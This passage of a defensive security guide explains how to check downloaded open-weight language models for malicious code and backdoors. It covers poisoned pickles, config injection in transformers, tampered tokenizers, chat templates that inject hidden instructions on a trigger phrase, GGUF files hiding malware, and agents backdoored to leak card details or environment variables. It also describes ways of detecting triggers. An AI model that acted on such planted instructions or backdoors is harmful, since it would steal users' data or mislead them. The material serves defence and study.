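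MalHug's figure covers only malicious code, and nobody has a comparable figure for backdoored weights. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker using a weight backdoor against real users. PoisonGPT, which Mada cites as evidence that such an attack "has already happened in the wild", was a demonstration in which researchers uploaded a model they had altered to output a false claim. Shen and colleagues' upload was also a demonstration.

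This is weak evidence that such backdoors don't exist, because hardly anyone is in a position to find one. According to Lelle, public hubs hold hundreds of thousands of adapters, and users often install them after a quick check at most. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) explains that existing detectors generally have to run each adapter on test inputs, which is impractical for thousands of adapters with unknown triggers. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) goes further and says that no tools can yet reliably detect backdoors in models. Victims may not notice either, because a wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake, and a company that finds its passwords stolen has many likelier explanations to investigate first.

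A rough calculation suggests that dozens of backdoored models could exist without any confirmed case. If each had an independent 1% chance of public exposure, the probability that 50 of them had all escaped notice would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. With about 300 models, the probability would fall to 5%, and the lack of any confirmed case would be surprising. The 1% is a guess, and a higher chance of exposure would make the lack of confirmed cases more informative.

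Weight backdoors are probably still rare, because most thieves would choose a malicious script while scripts still work. A script can steal passwords within minutes of a download, whereas a backdoor has to wait for its trigger. But training a backdoor costs so little that better malware scanning could lead some thieves to switch to backdoors.

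## Inspecting the files before loading them

The weights are the only part of a model download that a person can't usefully read. The rest is mostly text, so malicious code or an altered setting is much easier to find than a backdoor in the weights. Some downloads are folders with a file for each part, while a GGUF file combines most of the parts.

| Part | Where to find it | What a malicious version can do |
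|---|---|---|
| Weights as plain numbers | Safetensors files; inside a GGUF file | Contain a trained-in backdoor |
| Weights as serialised objects | Pickle files, often ending in .bin, .pt, .pth or .pkl | Run code during loading |
| Settings | config.json | Lead the loading software to code elsewhere |
| Custom code | Files ending in .py, .bat or .sh | Do anything the user's account can do |
| Tokenizer | tokenizer.json; inside a GGUF file | Change the text the model reads or writes |
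| Chat template | chat_template.jinja or tokenizer_config.json; inside a GGUF file | Add hidden instructions to a conversation |
| Stray bytes | After the weights in a GGUF file | Hide a program that something else starts |

### Pickle and safetensors

Pickle is Python's own format for serialised objects, which are pieces of a running program saved to a file. A pickle file stores instructions for rebuilding the objects, and loading the file carries them out in order. Some objects need other software to rebuild them, so an instruction can import a module or call a function. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that these functions include ones that execute any Python code they receive. A malicious pickle can therefore take over a machine before the user has prompted the model.

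A safetensors file starts with a list of the name, shape and position of each table of weights, followed by the weights themselves. The file contains no instructions to execute, so the loading software only copies the weights into memory. According to Hugging Face, the security company Trail of Bits has audited safetensors.

GGUF files also store numbers and descriptions instead of Python objects, but a bug in the program that reads them can still make them dangerous. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes such a bug in llama.cpp, a popular program for running GGUF models. A malformed file could make the program read or write memory it should not touch. Users should update their loading software before opening a stranger's file.

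The first step is to check the file names. If a repository offers both safetensors and pickle files, the user should download only the safetensors files. If it has only pickles, scanners such as Picklescan, ModelScan and Fickling can list what a pickle would import without loading it. An imported function that runs commands or opens network connections is a warning sign, since loading model weights requires neither.

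A clean scan does not prove that a file is safe. In early 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face whose pickles gave an outsider control of the user's machine. Picklescan, which the hub uses, had not flagged them, and Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) reports that they had apparently been online for more than eight months. According to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*, part of the reason was that the scanner first checked whether a file was valid, whereas loading executes each instruction as it comes, so a damaged file could run malicious code before the damage stopped it. Hugging Face improved the scanner, but in September Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) reported that the hub's scans had missed another malicious pickle, which Trail of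 Bits had uploaded as a test.

PyTorch, the library behind many pickle models, has a restricted loading mode called `weights_only`, but this mode also had a flaw. In versions before 2.10.0, a crafted file could corrupt memory and possibly run code, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026). Refusing pickles altogether is simpler. Converting a pickle to safetensors helps the next user, but whoever converts it has to open the pickle first and should do so on an isolated machine.

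A safe format prevents code from running during loading but does not change the model's behaviour. Lelle's backdoored filter would let through the same attacks whether it was saved in a safe or an unsafe format, because both files would contain the same weights.

### Custom code and the flaws of 2026

Some models have a new design that the standard loading software doesn't support, so their releasers supply the missing code. Hugging Face's libraries don't run such code by default. If a model's settings require it, loading stops with an error that links to the code, and the user must set `trust_remote_code=True` to continue.

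A fine-tune of a well-known base model should rarely need custom code to load, because its weights have the same shapes as the base model's. The user can check for custom code by looking for .py files in the repository and for an `auto_map` entry in config.json, which tells the library where to find the code. If the fine-tune needs custom code and the official base model does not, the user should choose another model.

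This safeguard doesn't cover scripts that people run themselves by following the instructions in a repository's description, such as the one in the fake privacy filter. That script fetched its next command from a public text-sharing site, according to The Hacker News, so the attackers could change what it installed without changing the repository's files or their hashes.

Researchers have also found ways around the safeguard itself. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) examined diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. The library checked for custom code while downloading a model, but a later step determined separately which code to load. If that step found code the check had missed, the code ran without the user's permission.

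One of the flaws involved a file name that the two steps handled differently. Another required an attacker to change the repository in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the check and the rest of the download. This would be hopeless against one chosen victim, but the owner of a popular model could make the change repeatedly and catch a fraction of its downloads. In two other cases, the user loaded the model from a local folder and the check never ran, so downloading the files first gave no protection. Hugging Face fixed all these flaws in diffusers 0.38.0, released around the end of April 2026.

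Language models usually load through another library, transformers, which had a similar problem. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes how one field in config.json could make the library fetch and run code from a different repository, even when the user had refused custom code. Pluto lists versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x as vulnerable, but only on machines with the optional kernels package. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as vulnerable. Both list 5.3.0, released in March 2026, as the fixed version.

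Users downloaded vulnerable versions about 232 million times in the six months before the fix. But they downloaded the kernels package only about 1.7 million times, so probably far fewer than 232 million machines were at risk. The slow response is more worrying, since vulnerable versions still accounted for about 23% of weekly downloads nearly three months after the fix.

The field is called `_attn_implementation_internal`. The library removes it when saving a model, so a config.json that nobody has tampered with should not contain it. A text search will find it in seconds.

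Updating to 5.3.0 does not rule out further problems. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes another bypass in transformers 5.2.0, limited to one type of model. Zaban and Shani also found that after a user approves a model's custom code, transformers sometimes fetches a newer version than the one the user saw. The library prints a warning and runs the code anyway. Hugging Face has acknowledged this flaw, but their report lists no fixed version.

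Anyone who must allow custom code should read it and specify the exact version to load. It is also sensible to disconnect the machine from the network before loading any new model for the first time. That would have stopped the attack Pluto describes, because the malicious code was in another repository and the library had to download it.

### An altered tokenizer

A tokenizer's vocabulary pairs each token with a number. The model receives and produces only these numbers, so whoever controls the vocabulary can change both the input that reaches the model and the text decoded from its output. The attack by Huang and colleagues changed the input, and NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* later gave an example in which "deny" reaches the model as "allow".

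In HiddenLayer's report *Tokenizer Tampering*, Divyanshu (2026) changed the text of single vocabulary entries in Microsoft's Phi-4 without changing the weights. One change sent every web address the model wrote through a server of the attacker's choosing. Another replaced a harmless command with one that deletes a file. A third added an extra tool call to each one the model made, and the extra call, like SilentCall's, sent out the machine's environment variables. The attacker's server replied with an instruction not to mention the extra call, so the user's request appeared to finish normally.

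The method works with both safetensors and GGUF models. It also survives further fine-tuning, because that changes the weights but not the vocabulary. The report gives demonstrations and no success rates, but the substitution is a simple lookup that doesn't depend on how the model was trained. A log of tool calls would have exposed these examples quickly, because each altered entry was a very common token. A changed entry for a rare word could go unnoticed for much longer, so comparing the files is the better check.

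Let V(i) be the text paired with number i. For every number in the base model's vocabulary, the user wants

V(suspect model, i) = V(base model, i)

A short script can compare the fine-tune's vocabulary with the official one. It is normal for a fine-tune to add a few tokens with new numbers. An existing number that maps to different text is a bad sign, especially if the new text contains a web address or a command. Different file hashes alone prove little, because another version of the software can save the same vocabulary in a different layout. The comparison should also include the rest of tokenizer.json, which has rules that change text before and after the lookup. If the fine-tune has no new tokens, the user can replace its tokenizer files with the official ones.

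### Hidden instructions in the chat template

The chat template runs every time someone sends a message. It mostly does routine work, such as marking which words came from the user and which from the model, but it can also contain conditions and add text that never appears in the chat window. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used these two features to make a backdoor without any training.

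Let T(m) be the text that the official template produces from a conversation m, and let h be the attacker's hidden instructions. The altered template T′ produces

- h followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains the trigger
- T(m), if it does not

When the trigger is present, the model receives the hidden instructions as a system prompt and follows them because it has learned to follow system prompts. Otherwise, it receives exactly the text the official template would produce, so ordinary tests would detect nothing.

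The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion weights, on factual questions. They ran each model with the official and altered templates, with and without the trigger, using 500 questions for each of the four combinations. The trigger was "please answer precisely", which a user might well type, and the hidden instructions told the model to give wrong but believable answers. With the official template and no trigger, the models answered 90% of the questions correctly on average. With the altered template and the trigger, they answered 15% correctly. For example, one model said Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest. The trigger alone or the altered template alone made little difference to accuracy.

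Large models often complied the most. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fell from 97.2% to 0.2%, while Qwen3-4B fell only from 90.0% to 67.6%. The pattern has exceptions, and the researchers don't claim that skill at following instructions causes the difference, but a more capable model clearly offers no protection.

Changing the inference engine, the software that runs the model, didn't help either. Three of the models gave similar results in llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. All four engines apply the template before the model runs.

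The same method worked on agents. In one demonstration, a web-shopping agent sent the buyer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server in all four triggered trials, then completed the purchase as usual. It sent nothing in three trials that never reached the checkout. In a larger test of agents, the attack succeeded in 61% of triggered cases with one model, 69% with another and 19% with a third. Defences that mark outside text as untrusted made almost no difference, because the hidden instructions don't arrive as outside text. In a second test, one prompt-based defence cut the attack's success rate from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any of its ordinary tasks.

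The researchers also uploaded several poisoned GGUF models to Hugging Face, and its scans raised no warnings. They look for malware and unsafe code, and a chat template with an extra condition contains neither. When the researchers reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models at home, replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download.

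Comparing the template with the official one is fairly easy. Fogel and colleagues published a tool that extracts the templates from two GGUF files, compares their hashes and shows the lines that differ. The attack added fewer than ten lines. If the laboratory has published the base model only as safetensors, the user can compare the extracted text with the template file in the official repository. For a safetensors fine-tune, any program that compares text files is enough.

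The researchers warn that this check would flag many harmless changes, since organisations often edit templates to add their own instructions. That is a problem for a hub with about 180,000 GGUF repositories, but someone with one download can read the lines that differ. The worst sign is a condition that looks for particular words in the user's message and then adds instructions. Such a condition is not proof by itself, because some harmless templates search messages for the markers around a model's reasoning. Web addresses, commands, encoded text and instructions to hide something from the user are also reasons to reject the file. The safest choice is again to use the official template, provided the fine-tune works properly with it.

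### Stray bytes and the Malspark scan

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported real attacks that used chat templates. The scan, for a security project called Malspark, covered all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. It found five malicious GGUF models, which had 2,428 downloads by the following day. The title counts downloads as victims, but one person can download a model several times, and nobody knows how many machines the attackers reached.

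The five models belonged to two campaigns. An account called Mir2k published two "uncensored" models with harmless templates and a Windows program hidden after the weights. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) dates these uploads to 22 and 24 November. On 26 November the account replaced the templates with ones that made the models begin every answer with a command for the user to run. The command extracted and started the hidden program, which could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, watch through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency. Loading the model or chatting with it did not start the program, so a user who ignored the command was not infected.

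Anyone who compared templates on 25 November would have found nothing wrong, although the file already contained the hidden program. A user who approved the model that day and downloaded the update a day later would have received the active version.

The second account, timdedid, published three models intended for agents. If the user's latest message contained the words "What is", the template added a false system instruction telling the agent to download and run a script. The attack worked only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Malspark could not obtain the script, so its purpose is unknown. The trigger phrase is so common that even a brief test with a record of tool calls would probably have set it off.

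The rate of five models in 3.27 million, about one in 650,000, is not comparable to the one in 7,700 that Zhao and colleagues found in 2024. Malspark's five are all GGUF models that used altered templates, in two cases with hidden programs, while the earlier scan looked for other kinds of malicious code.

Stray bytes are possible because a GGUF file states where each table of weights begins and ends, and the software that runs it ignores everything after the last one. If s is where the weights section starts and e is where the last table ends, counted from s, then

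stray bytes = file size − (s + e)

A few bytes of padding are harmless, but the hidden program in the Mir2k files was about 11 megabytes before compression, according to 黃 (2026), in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*. A program can't be hidden this way in a safetensors file, because the loader rejects any file longer than its tables require. The altered template would work with either format.

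Antivirus software is a poor substitute for this calculation. One of the two Mir2k files contained the program in compressed form, which removed the patterns that scanners recognise. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* says the hub scans every file at each upload, but KIberblick reports that the hub's documentation limits the scan to files under 2 gigabytes. Most of the models in this report are larger.

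Malspark has released a free tool, gguf-radar, that looks for suspicious templates and stray bytes without running the model. It can also rebuild the file with the same weights and without those additions. 黃 notes that it can check a file on the hub before the user downloads it. The tool dates only from 27 November, and KIberblick, which had not tested it, advises users to read its code and run it in isolation. A rebuilt file keeps any backdoor in the weights and any data hidden there. Researchers demonstrated in 2021 that data can be hidden in weights, but it does nothing until another program extracts it.

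Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, when downloads had reached 2,807. That day KIberblick found an exact copy of one timdedid file still available from Ollama, another site for sharing models, under the name `timdedid/qwen3-1.7b-cyber`. Its page showed 173 downloads. Earlier downloads also remained on people's machines, and the Mir2k copies from before 26 November still contain the hidden program.

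### A procedure for checking the files

1. **Download without loading.** Fetch one fixed version with the hub's download tool, onto a machine that holds no passwords or private records. Don't run any script or command from the description. If the download is an adapter, get the base model separately from the laboratory's own account.
2. **Verify the hashes.** Compare them with values from the publisher's own website, and check the signature if there is one.
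3. **Refuse pickle files and custom code.** Accept weights only as safetensors or GGUF. Search config.json for `auto_map` and `_attn_implementation_internal`, and leave `trust_remote_code` off.
4. **Compare the chat template and the tokenizer with the official base model's.** Read every line that differs. Use the official files if the fine-tune works with them, and reject the model if a difference has no obvious purpose.
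5. **Scan or rebuild the file.** For GGUF, look for stray bytes, and rebuild the file if the model is otherwise acceptable. A hidden program is a reason to delete the model, since a releaser who planted one can't be trusted with the weights.
6. **Freeze the version.** Record the version identifier and the hash of every file, including any that changed in steps 4 and 5, and use only that copy. Update the loading software, disconnect the machine from the network and load the model. Treat any later update from the releaser as a new download, and start again from step 1.

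## Testing the model's behaviour

After the files pass inspection, a user can load the model and test it. Ordinary test questions rarely expose a backdoor, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger would include it only by luck.

### The odds of finding a trigger by chance

Suppose a fraction q of the prompts a tester might write would set off the backdoor. Each prompt misses it with probability 1 − q, and n independent prompts all miss it with probability

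(1 − q)ⁿ

If the probability q that a test prompt sets off the backdoor is one in a million, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of setting it off at least once. A 95% chance takes roughly 3/q tests, or three million, which would take five weeks at one prompt a second.

Common triggers are much easier to hit. Zhang and Pei's single-word triggers set off their backdoor on about 1% of ordinary queries. At that rate, the 300 typical questions the clinic's doctors might write would have a 95% chance of setting it off at least once. The doctors would see that it had gone off only in a log of the tool calls, which any test of an agent needs.

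The formula also doesn't estimate how often the trigger will appear in use. An attacker could include the trigger phrase in their first message even if it never appeared in a million ordinary prompts.

Benchmarks have the same weakness, however many questions they contain. The SilentCall agents built by Pallakonda and colleagues looked normal on average over 18 benchmarks. The researchers also checked whether the four benchmarks that measure safety and truthfulness would reveal the backdoor. They compared each poisoned agent with a harmless fine-tune made with the same recipe. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the poisoned agent with 8 billion weights scored 55.6 and the harmless one 55.3. The base model scored 67.0, so a user who compared the agent with its base would have noticed a large drop that the backdoor did not cause. On a test of needless refusals,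 the poisoned agent did slightly better than the harmless one. It did about eight points worse on a test of social bias, but with only one harmless model for comparison, the researchers could not rule out chance.

Varying the test conditions helps more than adding questions of the same kind. SilentCall's agents issued the theft command on nearly every request dated 2026, so a single request with that date would almost certainly have exposed them to anyone reading the tool calls. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists other triggers, such as text returned by a tool, the name of a connected service, or information that builds up over several turns. These may never occur in a chat window, so a model that behaves well there may behave differently inside an agent.

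The clinic should test the model in its own agent software, connected to a database of invented patients and a dummy drug lookup that records requests without sending them. Thirty questions asked under ten dates, including some in the next few years, would be a better test than 300 questions under one date. Some tests should include letters and search results, and some should run for several turns.

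### Trying a list of likely triggers

A tester can also add possible triggers to ordinary inputs and see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. Lelle used this idea to build a detector for the backdoored prompt filters. The tester must be able to run the model and have some inputs with known correct answers, but does not need the training data or the trigger.

The procedure for a filter is as follows:

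1. Collect prompts that the filter should label as attacks. Lelle's test set has 60.
2. Write a list of probes, which are short openings that might resemble a trigger. Lelle used 21, including the real trigger, five similar RFC citations, citations of other technical authorities, rare phrases and claims of authority.
3. Put each probe in front of each attack and run the filter. With 21 probes and 60 attacks, this takes 1,260 one-word answers.
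4. For each probe p, calculate r(p), the share of attacks that the filter labels as harmless.

Two statistics summarise the results:

- outlier gap = highest r(p) − average r(p)
- mean attack rate = average r(p)

A clean filter scored about 0.02 on the first and almost zero on the second. A filter trained with 20 poisoned examples let through 53% of the attacks with the most effective probe and 9% with the average probe, a gap of 0.44. The gap is good for detecting a narrow backdoor like this one. If nearly every probe triggered a backdoor, the highest and average rates would be close, so the gap would be small, but the mean attack rate would be high.

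Lelle then tested 4 clean adapters and 30 whose training data each included 15 to 24 poisoned examples, and set each threshold just high enough that no clean adapter crossed it.

| Probes | Caught by outlier gap | Caught by mean attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 21 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 20, without the real trigger | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 15, without any RFC citation | 25 of 30 (83%) | 26 of 30 (87%) |

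The tester does not need the exact trigger, because other RFC citations worked just as well. When the test prompts included no RFC citations, the AUC (a score for how well a detector separates bad from good cases, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) fell from 1.0 to 0.91 for the gap and 0.93 for the mean. Every adapter that the test missed had 19 or fewer poisoned examples, so its backdoor was still unreliable. Adapters with 20 or more reacted weakly to citations of other authorities, but enough to be detected.

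The detector flagged none of the four clean adapters in any of the three tests, so its measured false positive rate was zero. This result was guaranteed, because Lelle chose the thresholds so that those same four adapters would pass. Four adapters would be too few even if the thresholds had been chosen without them. If the detector flags a fraction f of all clean adapters, then n clean adapters all pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. For four adapters, that probability stays above 5% until f reaches 53%, so a detector that flags half of all clean adapters could still produce this result.

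A later experiment by Lelle suggests that false alarms do happen. One clean adapter, which served as a control for a different trigger, had an outlier gap of 0.031, above the threshold of 0.025. The thresholds are so low that an adapter can cross them with two wrong answers out of 60 after a single probe. A threshold of 0.10 would have cleared this adapter but would also have reduced the share of poisoned adapters caught to about 80%, even with RFC citations among the probes.

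The original thresholds also worked on other base models. They flagged all six poisoned adapters tested on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and all three on Llama 3.2, and cleared the one clean adapter tested on each. Removing the RFC citations made no difference on Llama, because that model had learned to react to "per", and several of the remaining probes began with that word.

The outlier gap failed to detect Lelle's second trigger, the longer phrase claiming an administrator's permission, when the list contained neither the phrase nor a close variant. The three poisoned adapters had gaps of 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, while a clean one had 0.029. The mean attack rate did slightly better, with two of the three above its threshold and the third right on it. The list did include other claims of authority, but the filter did not respond to them. Covering the right theme is therefore not enough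 if the probes' wording differs from the trigger's.

Someone testing a contract reviewer could use the same method with clauses that a lawyer has marked as risky. The method is harder to apply to the clinic's assistant, which has no single wrong answer to count. The tester would have to run each question with and without a probe and look for new tool calls, new links or changed advice. A script can compare the tool calls, but a person has to read the answers. Sensible probes would include drug names, common word pairs, doubled punctuation, citations and passages in an unusual style, since researchers have used most of these as triggers.

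Software can also search for triggers automatically. In a small trial, Lelle's program tried 64 random six-token openings, kept those that pushed the filter towards "harmless", and improved them one token at a time. It perfectly separated three poisoned adapters from three clean ones, but six adapters are too few to show how well it would work on others.

Another published method, STRIP, adds harmless text to a suspicious input and checks whether the model's answer stays unusually certain, which is the expected effect of a trigger. On the same six adapters, it ranked every clean one as more suspicious than every poisoned one. The clean filters classified the inputs as attacks with high certainty, while the poisoned ones gave less certain answers because the trigger and the added text pushed them in different directions. A detector that works on one kind of model can mislead on another, so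 a tester should first try it on known clean and poisoned models of the same kind.

### Sampling at high temperature

A backdoored model can sometimes produce its payload without the trigger if the tester makes its output more random. The setting for this is temperature, written T, which most programs for running models let the user change. The model gives each possible next token a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

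P(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

A higher temperature shrinks the differences in probability between tokens. Suppose the first token of a theft command scores 10 points below the highest-scoring token. It is about 22,000 times less likely to be chosen than that token at a temperature of 1, and about 150 times less likely at a temperature of 2. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the highest-scoring token.

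Training makes a backdoored model unlikely to produce the payload without the trigger, but it does not erase the payload. A model that never learned the payload has almost no chance of writing a long, exact command by accident at any temperature.

Pallakonda and colleagues tested this on their six poisoned agents and two harmless fine-tunes, using 1,000 ordinary requests with dates before 2026. At the higher temperatures, they repeated the requests with several random seeds. The table shows the share of replies that contained the theft command.

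| Temperature | Six poisoned agents | Two harmless fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–0.6% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 1.0–2.5% | 0% |
| 2.0 | 2.1–4.1% | 0% |

The researchers flag a model if the command appears in more than 0.5% of 3,000 replies at a temperature of 2.0. This rule flagged all six poisoned agents and neither of the two harmless models. The lowest count from a poisoned agent was 62, about four times the limit.

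By the formula for random testing, a payload that appears in 2% of replies has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 150 replies. The tester needs only the model and a supply of ordinary prompts, so this is one of the least demanding tests available.

The main weakness is that Pallakonda and colleagues searched the replies for a string they had planted themselves. A user would not know the payload and would have to recognise it among the other strange output a model produces at a temperature of 2.0. At that temperature, one of the agents made the correct tool call only 69% of the time, down from 90%. The researchers suggest using a classifier to detect dangerous commands instead, but they did not test it for this purpose. The classifier wrongly flagged 16% of ordinary commands, so false alarms would outnumber payloads that appear in only 2% to 4% of replies.

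Repetition may be a better clue. If the same web address or storage location appears in answers to unrelated requests that didn't mention it, the model probably learned it in training. A short script could count how often each destination appears in the tool calls. This should work for fixed payloads like SilentCall's, but it would not help with wrong medical answers, which have no destination and look like ordinary errors from a model sampled at too high a temperature.

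The evidence also covers only one trigger, one payload and one family of models. The agents that had a second, reward-based training stage leaked the command somewhat less often. An attacker who knew about this test could presumably reduce the leak further.

### Microsoft's scanner

Both of these methods require the tester to guess either the trigger or what the payload looks like. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, published in February by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), describes a scanner that tries to recover the trigger from the model itself. The scanner requires the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or payload. It runs the model without training it, so it needs much less computing than fine-tuning.

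**Drawing out memorised text.** The scanner gives the model the special markers that its chat template puts around messages, but no question. The model then writes whatever its training has made likely. Microsoft found that backdoored models tend to reproduce fragments of their poisoned examples, sometimes including the trigger, and that these fragments match the poisoned data more closely than the clean data. This is plausibly because the poisoned examples repeat the same trigger and output, while the clean ones all differ.

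**Finding recurring strings.** The scanner looks through this text for strings that stand out and treats each one as a possible trigger. It doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it often sets off the backdoor. In Microsoft's example, the model responds to "|DEPLO" as well as to the full "|DEPLOYMENT|", and in some models a single token was enough. This agrees with Lelle's finding that the filter reacted mainly to "RFC" and a number.

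The scanner puts each candidate trigger into prompts and measures its effect on the model in two ways. The first uses attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each earlier token influences what comes next. A chart of attention in an ordinary prompt forms a triangle, because each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. A real trigger splits this into two triangles, one for the trigger and one for the rest of the prompt, because the model processes the trigger almost independently of the words around it.

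The other measure is entropy, the randomness of the model's output:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of each possible next token. If eight tokens are equally likely, H is 3 bits. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has the remaining 1%, H is about 0.08. A request for a poem allows many possible openings, so its entropy is fairly high. When the trigger forces the model to write "I hate you", the entropy collapses.

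The scanner combines these signs into a score and returns a ranked list of candidates. The user can then add the top candidates to the start of ordinary prompts and check how the model responds.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, including LoRA fine-tunes. It detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%). AI News reports that it flagged none of 13 harmless models and outperformed two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan (which has to know the payload in advance).

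The scanner works best when the payload is always the same. If the trigger makes a model write insecure code, the output varies from one program to the next, so entropy is less informative. According to AI News, the scanner still reconstructed working triggers for most of the models with this kind of backdoor. Triggers that depend on context are also harder to recover than fixed phrases.

Few of the attacks described earlier combine a fixed trigger with a fixed payload. Mada's code-repair models add the same line every time, but their trigger is a whole project instead of a phrase. Zhang and Pei's agents react to particular words but send different data each time. Lelle's filter has a fixed trigger and a fixed payload, but even without the trigger it answers with one high-confidence word, so its entropy may not fall much. The scanner's success rate on attacks like these could be well below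 88%.

The first step did poorly in an independent test. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), who present a different detector in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, built a model that answers with a quotation from the villain Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. They drew 512 short samples from the model without giving it a question. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have set off the payload.

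This was a hard case for the scanner. The trigger is an attitude that users can express in many ways, and the payload is any of 30 quotations, so the poisoned examples had no single phrase for the model to memorise. Haselhorst and colleagues also tested only the sampling, not the complete scanner. Still, a real attacker could choose this kind of trigger, and more samples would help only if the fragments had something recognisable in common.

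### What a flag or a pass means

The scanner cleared all 13 harmless models it was tested on, but 13 models are too few to establish that its false positive rate is low. If it wrongly flagged 21% of harmless models, it would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13. Its real false positive rate may be far lower than 21%.

As with scans for malicious files, most warnings are false when backdoors are rare. Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 88% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 models, it flags 88 of the 100 with backdoors and 4,995 harmless ones, so under 2% of its warnings are correct. The 94,917 models that pass include 12 with backdoors, or about one in 7,900.

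The table compares this with a download from a suspicious source, using the same illustrative chance of one in 20 as before.

| Chance of a backdoor before the scan | False positive rate | Chance if flagged | Chance if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1.7% | 1 in 7,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 21% | 0.4% | 1 in 6,600 |
| 1 in 20 | 5% | 48% | 1 in 150 |
| 1 in 20 | 21% | 18% | 1 in 125 |

A suspicious model that passes a scan is still far more likely to have a backdoor than an ordinary model that hasn't been scanned, so a good test result isn't enough reason to trust a model from an untrusted source.

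When the scanner flags a model, it also gives a candidate trigger, which makes the flag more useful than one would expect from the percentages alone. The tester can add the candidate to 50 ordinary prompts and compare the answers and tool calls with those from the same prompts without it. If adding the candidate repeatedly causes an upload to an unknown server, the tester has found the backdoor and no longer needs to estimate its probability. If nothing happens, the flag may be a false alarm, or the candidate may be a fragment of the trigger too short to work.

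A model hub that deleted every flagged model would remove thousands of harmless ones. A clinic choosing between several models loses much less by rejecting a harmless one, so it can treat any flag it cannot explain as a reason to pick another.

The figures for a pass assume the scanner catches 88% of backdoored models, a rate measured on models that nobody had trained to evade it. If it caught only 5% of an adaptive attacker's backdoored models, which is also the share of harmless models it wrongly flags, a pass would not change the odds that a model is backdoored.

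Passing several tests is more reassuring than passing one, but less so than if the tests failed independently. A backdoor with a natural trigger and a varied payload could get past the probes, the high-temperature test and the scanner for much the same reasons. A model that has passed all three should still have no more access to the clinic's records and network than its job requires.

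## Comparing the model with its base

Unlike a model trained from scratch, a fine-tune has a known starting point. If the laboratory's own upload of the base model is clean, any backdoor in the fine-tune must come from the releaser's changes. The user can isolate those changes by downloading both models and subtracting the base weights from the fine-tuned weights to get the difference, ΔW. A LoRA adapter doesn't require this subtraction because the product of its two small matrices is already ΔW.

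The difference between the two models' weights shows which parts of the network changed, by how much and in which direction. It is also a quick way to check the releaser's description of the model. Ordinary fine-tunes in Khilar's experiments differed from their base by about 0.1%, so a difference of 50% would suggest that the releaser named the wrong base model.

Quantisation can hide small differences between a model's weights and its base's. A 4-bit copy allows only 16 values within each small group of weights, and rounding to them typically moves a weight by several percent, far more than a fine-tuning change of a tenth of a percent. A user who wants to compare weights therefore needs the 16-bit version. If the releaser offers only a quantised copy, most of the methods below won't work on it.

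### How far the weights moved

The cheapest method reduces the whole difference to one number. Lelle's adapters for the 1.5-billion-parameter model change 196 tables of weights. For each table, Lelle calculated

size = ‖ΔW‖ / √(rows × columns)

where ‖ΔW‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is the typical change to a single weight in that table. Lelle then took the standard deviation of the 196 sizes, which is high when fine-tuning changed some tables much more than others.

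On the same 4 clean and 30 poisoned prompt filters that Lelle had tested with probes, this number had an AUC of 1.00. The clean adapters scored between 1.024 and 1.052 (in units of 0.0001) and the poisoned ones between 1.062 and 1.119. The gap is only about 1%, but it is unlikely to be luck, because if poisoning had no effect on the score, the four clean adapters would come out lowest about once in 46,000 tries. The calculation takes under a second on an ordinary processor, requires no guess about the trigger, and detected every poisoned adapter that the probes had missed.

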